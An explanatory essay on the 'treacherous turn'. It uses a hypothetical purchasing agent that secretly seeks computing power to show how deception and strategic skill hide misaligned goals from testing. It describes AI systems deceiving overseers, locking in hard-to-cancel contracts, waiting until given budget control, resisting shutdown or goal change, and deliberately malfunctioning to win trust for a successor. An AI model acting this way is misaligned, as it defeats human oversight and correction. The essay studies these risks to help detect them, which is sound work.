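Imagine an AI agent that does a company's purchasing. Its training accidentally gave it the goal of getting as much computing power as possible, and the company doesn't know this. What the company sees depends on how good the agent is at deception and strategy.

| | Low strategic competence | High strategic competence |
|---|---|---|
| Low deception | It orders servers that nobody asked for and gives the real reason on the order form. | It makes other departments depend on its servers and signs contracts that are hard to cancel, but explains why when anyone asks. |
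| High deception | It gives a manager a convincing excuse for an order, but the invoice reaches the finance department a week later. | It buys only what it should until the company gives it control of the whole budget. |

A deceptive agent that is good at both theory of mind and planning looks just like an honest one. Suppose a company tests 100 agents, of which 70 have good aims, 20 have bad aims and deceive poorly, and 10 have bad aims and deceive well. If the tests catch all 20 poor deceivers and no others, 80 agents remain, and 10 of those (12.5%) have bad aims. Repeating the same tests won't reduce that figure.

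If an agent's strategic competence improves first, the company gets plenty of evidence because it can see the agent's plans grow, but that evidence may come too late. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the Alignment Forum, notes that a sufficiently capable agent can resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. In this example, the company might discover the plan only when it can no longer afford to cancel the contracts.

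If deception improves first, the warning will be failed excuses, which people will notice only if they check what the agent tells them. Baum and colleagues point out that a poor deceiver can succeed when people aren't looking hard, and that a skilled one can fail when they are. If a company catches ten lies one year and three the next, the agent may be lying less often or more skilfully. Checking a random sample of its statements against records the agent can't alter would help show which.

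If both abilities improve between tests, the clumsy orders are the only warning the company gets. The developer would probably respond by training the agent not to make such orders. When the next version behaves perfectly, the training may have changed its goal or only taught it to wait. The researchers in Bostrom's scenario would count the good behavior as more evidence that smarter systems are safer.

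Some agents may give no warning. *Treacherous Turn* suggests that a weak agent may cooperate because cooperation and trade are its best ways to get what it wants. The purchasing agent might find that doing excellent work gets it more computing power than breaking the rules would. Like the system that wanted a happy sponsor, it would have nothing to hide until a better option appeared. A visible failure isn't always reliable evidence either. Bostrom imagines a system that deliberately malfunctions in a reassuring way so that its engineers trust its successor, which will have a similar goal. That would take great skill at both deception and strategy, so it's an unlikely explanation for a weak system's mistakes.

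Goertzel suggests looking for treacherous turns in experiments with AI systems below human level. Researchers could give systems a goal that conflicts with their instructions, increase their abilities in small steps, and record whether open misbehaviour or successful concealment appears first. Repeating this with different kinds of training would show whether the order stays the same or depends on the training. These experiments would provide more direct evidence about AI than studies of patients can, but they would miss a turn that begins only when a system is strong enough to do better by not cooperating.
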